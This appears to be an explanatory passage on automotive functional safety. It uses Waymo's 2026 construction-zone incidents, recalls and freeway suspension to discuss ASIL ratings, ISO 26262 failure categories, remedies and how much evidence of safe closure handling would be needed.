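The same problem led to Waymo's suspension from freeways in November 2026, even though its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. On 11 April, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated all 3,871 affected cars in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

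The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes how another car tried a day later to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco, until an officer swerved in front of it.

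On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The new recall covers 4,488 cars, and at the end of November the only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

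An ASIL rating would probably have marked this hazard as serious. A car that drives into a work zone at freeway speed can kill the people working there (S3), and neither they nor the passengers can reliably prevent the crash (C3). The rating is then ASIL B if the car meets a closure a few times a year, ASIL C if it meets one every month, and ASIL D if it meets one on almost every drive. A robotaxi drives all day, so ASIL C or D seems likely.

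The rating would not have shown that the cars misread closures. Waymo's engineers surely knew that freeways have construction zones, and the hard part was recognising an unusual one and responding correctly. If the network overlooked the cones, the failure was a performance insufficiency. If the car recognised the cones but its rules prioritised another hazard, the software may have met a specification that was wrong. Neither would be a malfunction under ISO 26262, whereas a programming error would be, but Waymo's filing mentions none.

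The remedy also depends on this distinction. More training images of cones may help a network that fails to detect them, but not a driving policy that steers the car between them. Waymo changed both in June and made the car slow down when it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down reduces the harm if the other two changes fail, much like BMW's limit on the speed difference between the car and neighbouring traffic.

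Work at ASIL D might still have helped indirectly, because engineers would have needed a strong reason to rely on cameras, lidar and radar alone. The software behind all three can misinterpret the same row of cones. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a list of roadworks from the highway authority would have been a largely independent source of information. Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned closures. A list of planned roadworks doesn't help when a crew closes a lane at short notice or the police hold back traffic.

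BMW excluded construction zones from its operational design domain, which is safer, but the car must still recognise a zone in time to hand over to the driver. Waymo's cars have no driver to hand over to, and remote staff can help only if the car detects a problem or a person notices one.

The problem didn't show up in Waymo's excellent crash record either, because none of these cars hit anybody. The company found it by reviewing individual events, and the DMV intervened six days after the Burlingame incident. For hazards that rarely end in a crash, near misses can therefore provide evidence much earlier than injury statistics.

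The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Counting trouble-free trips would overstate the evidence, because all cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. This is why the thirteen times cars entered closures in April and May fell on only three days. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without an error, however many cars drove past each one.
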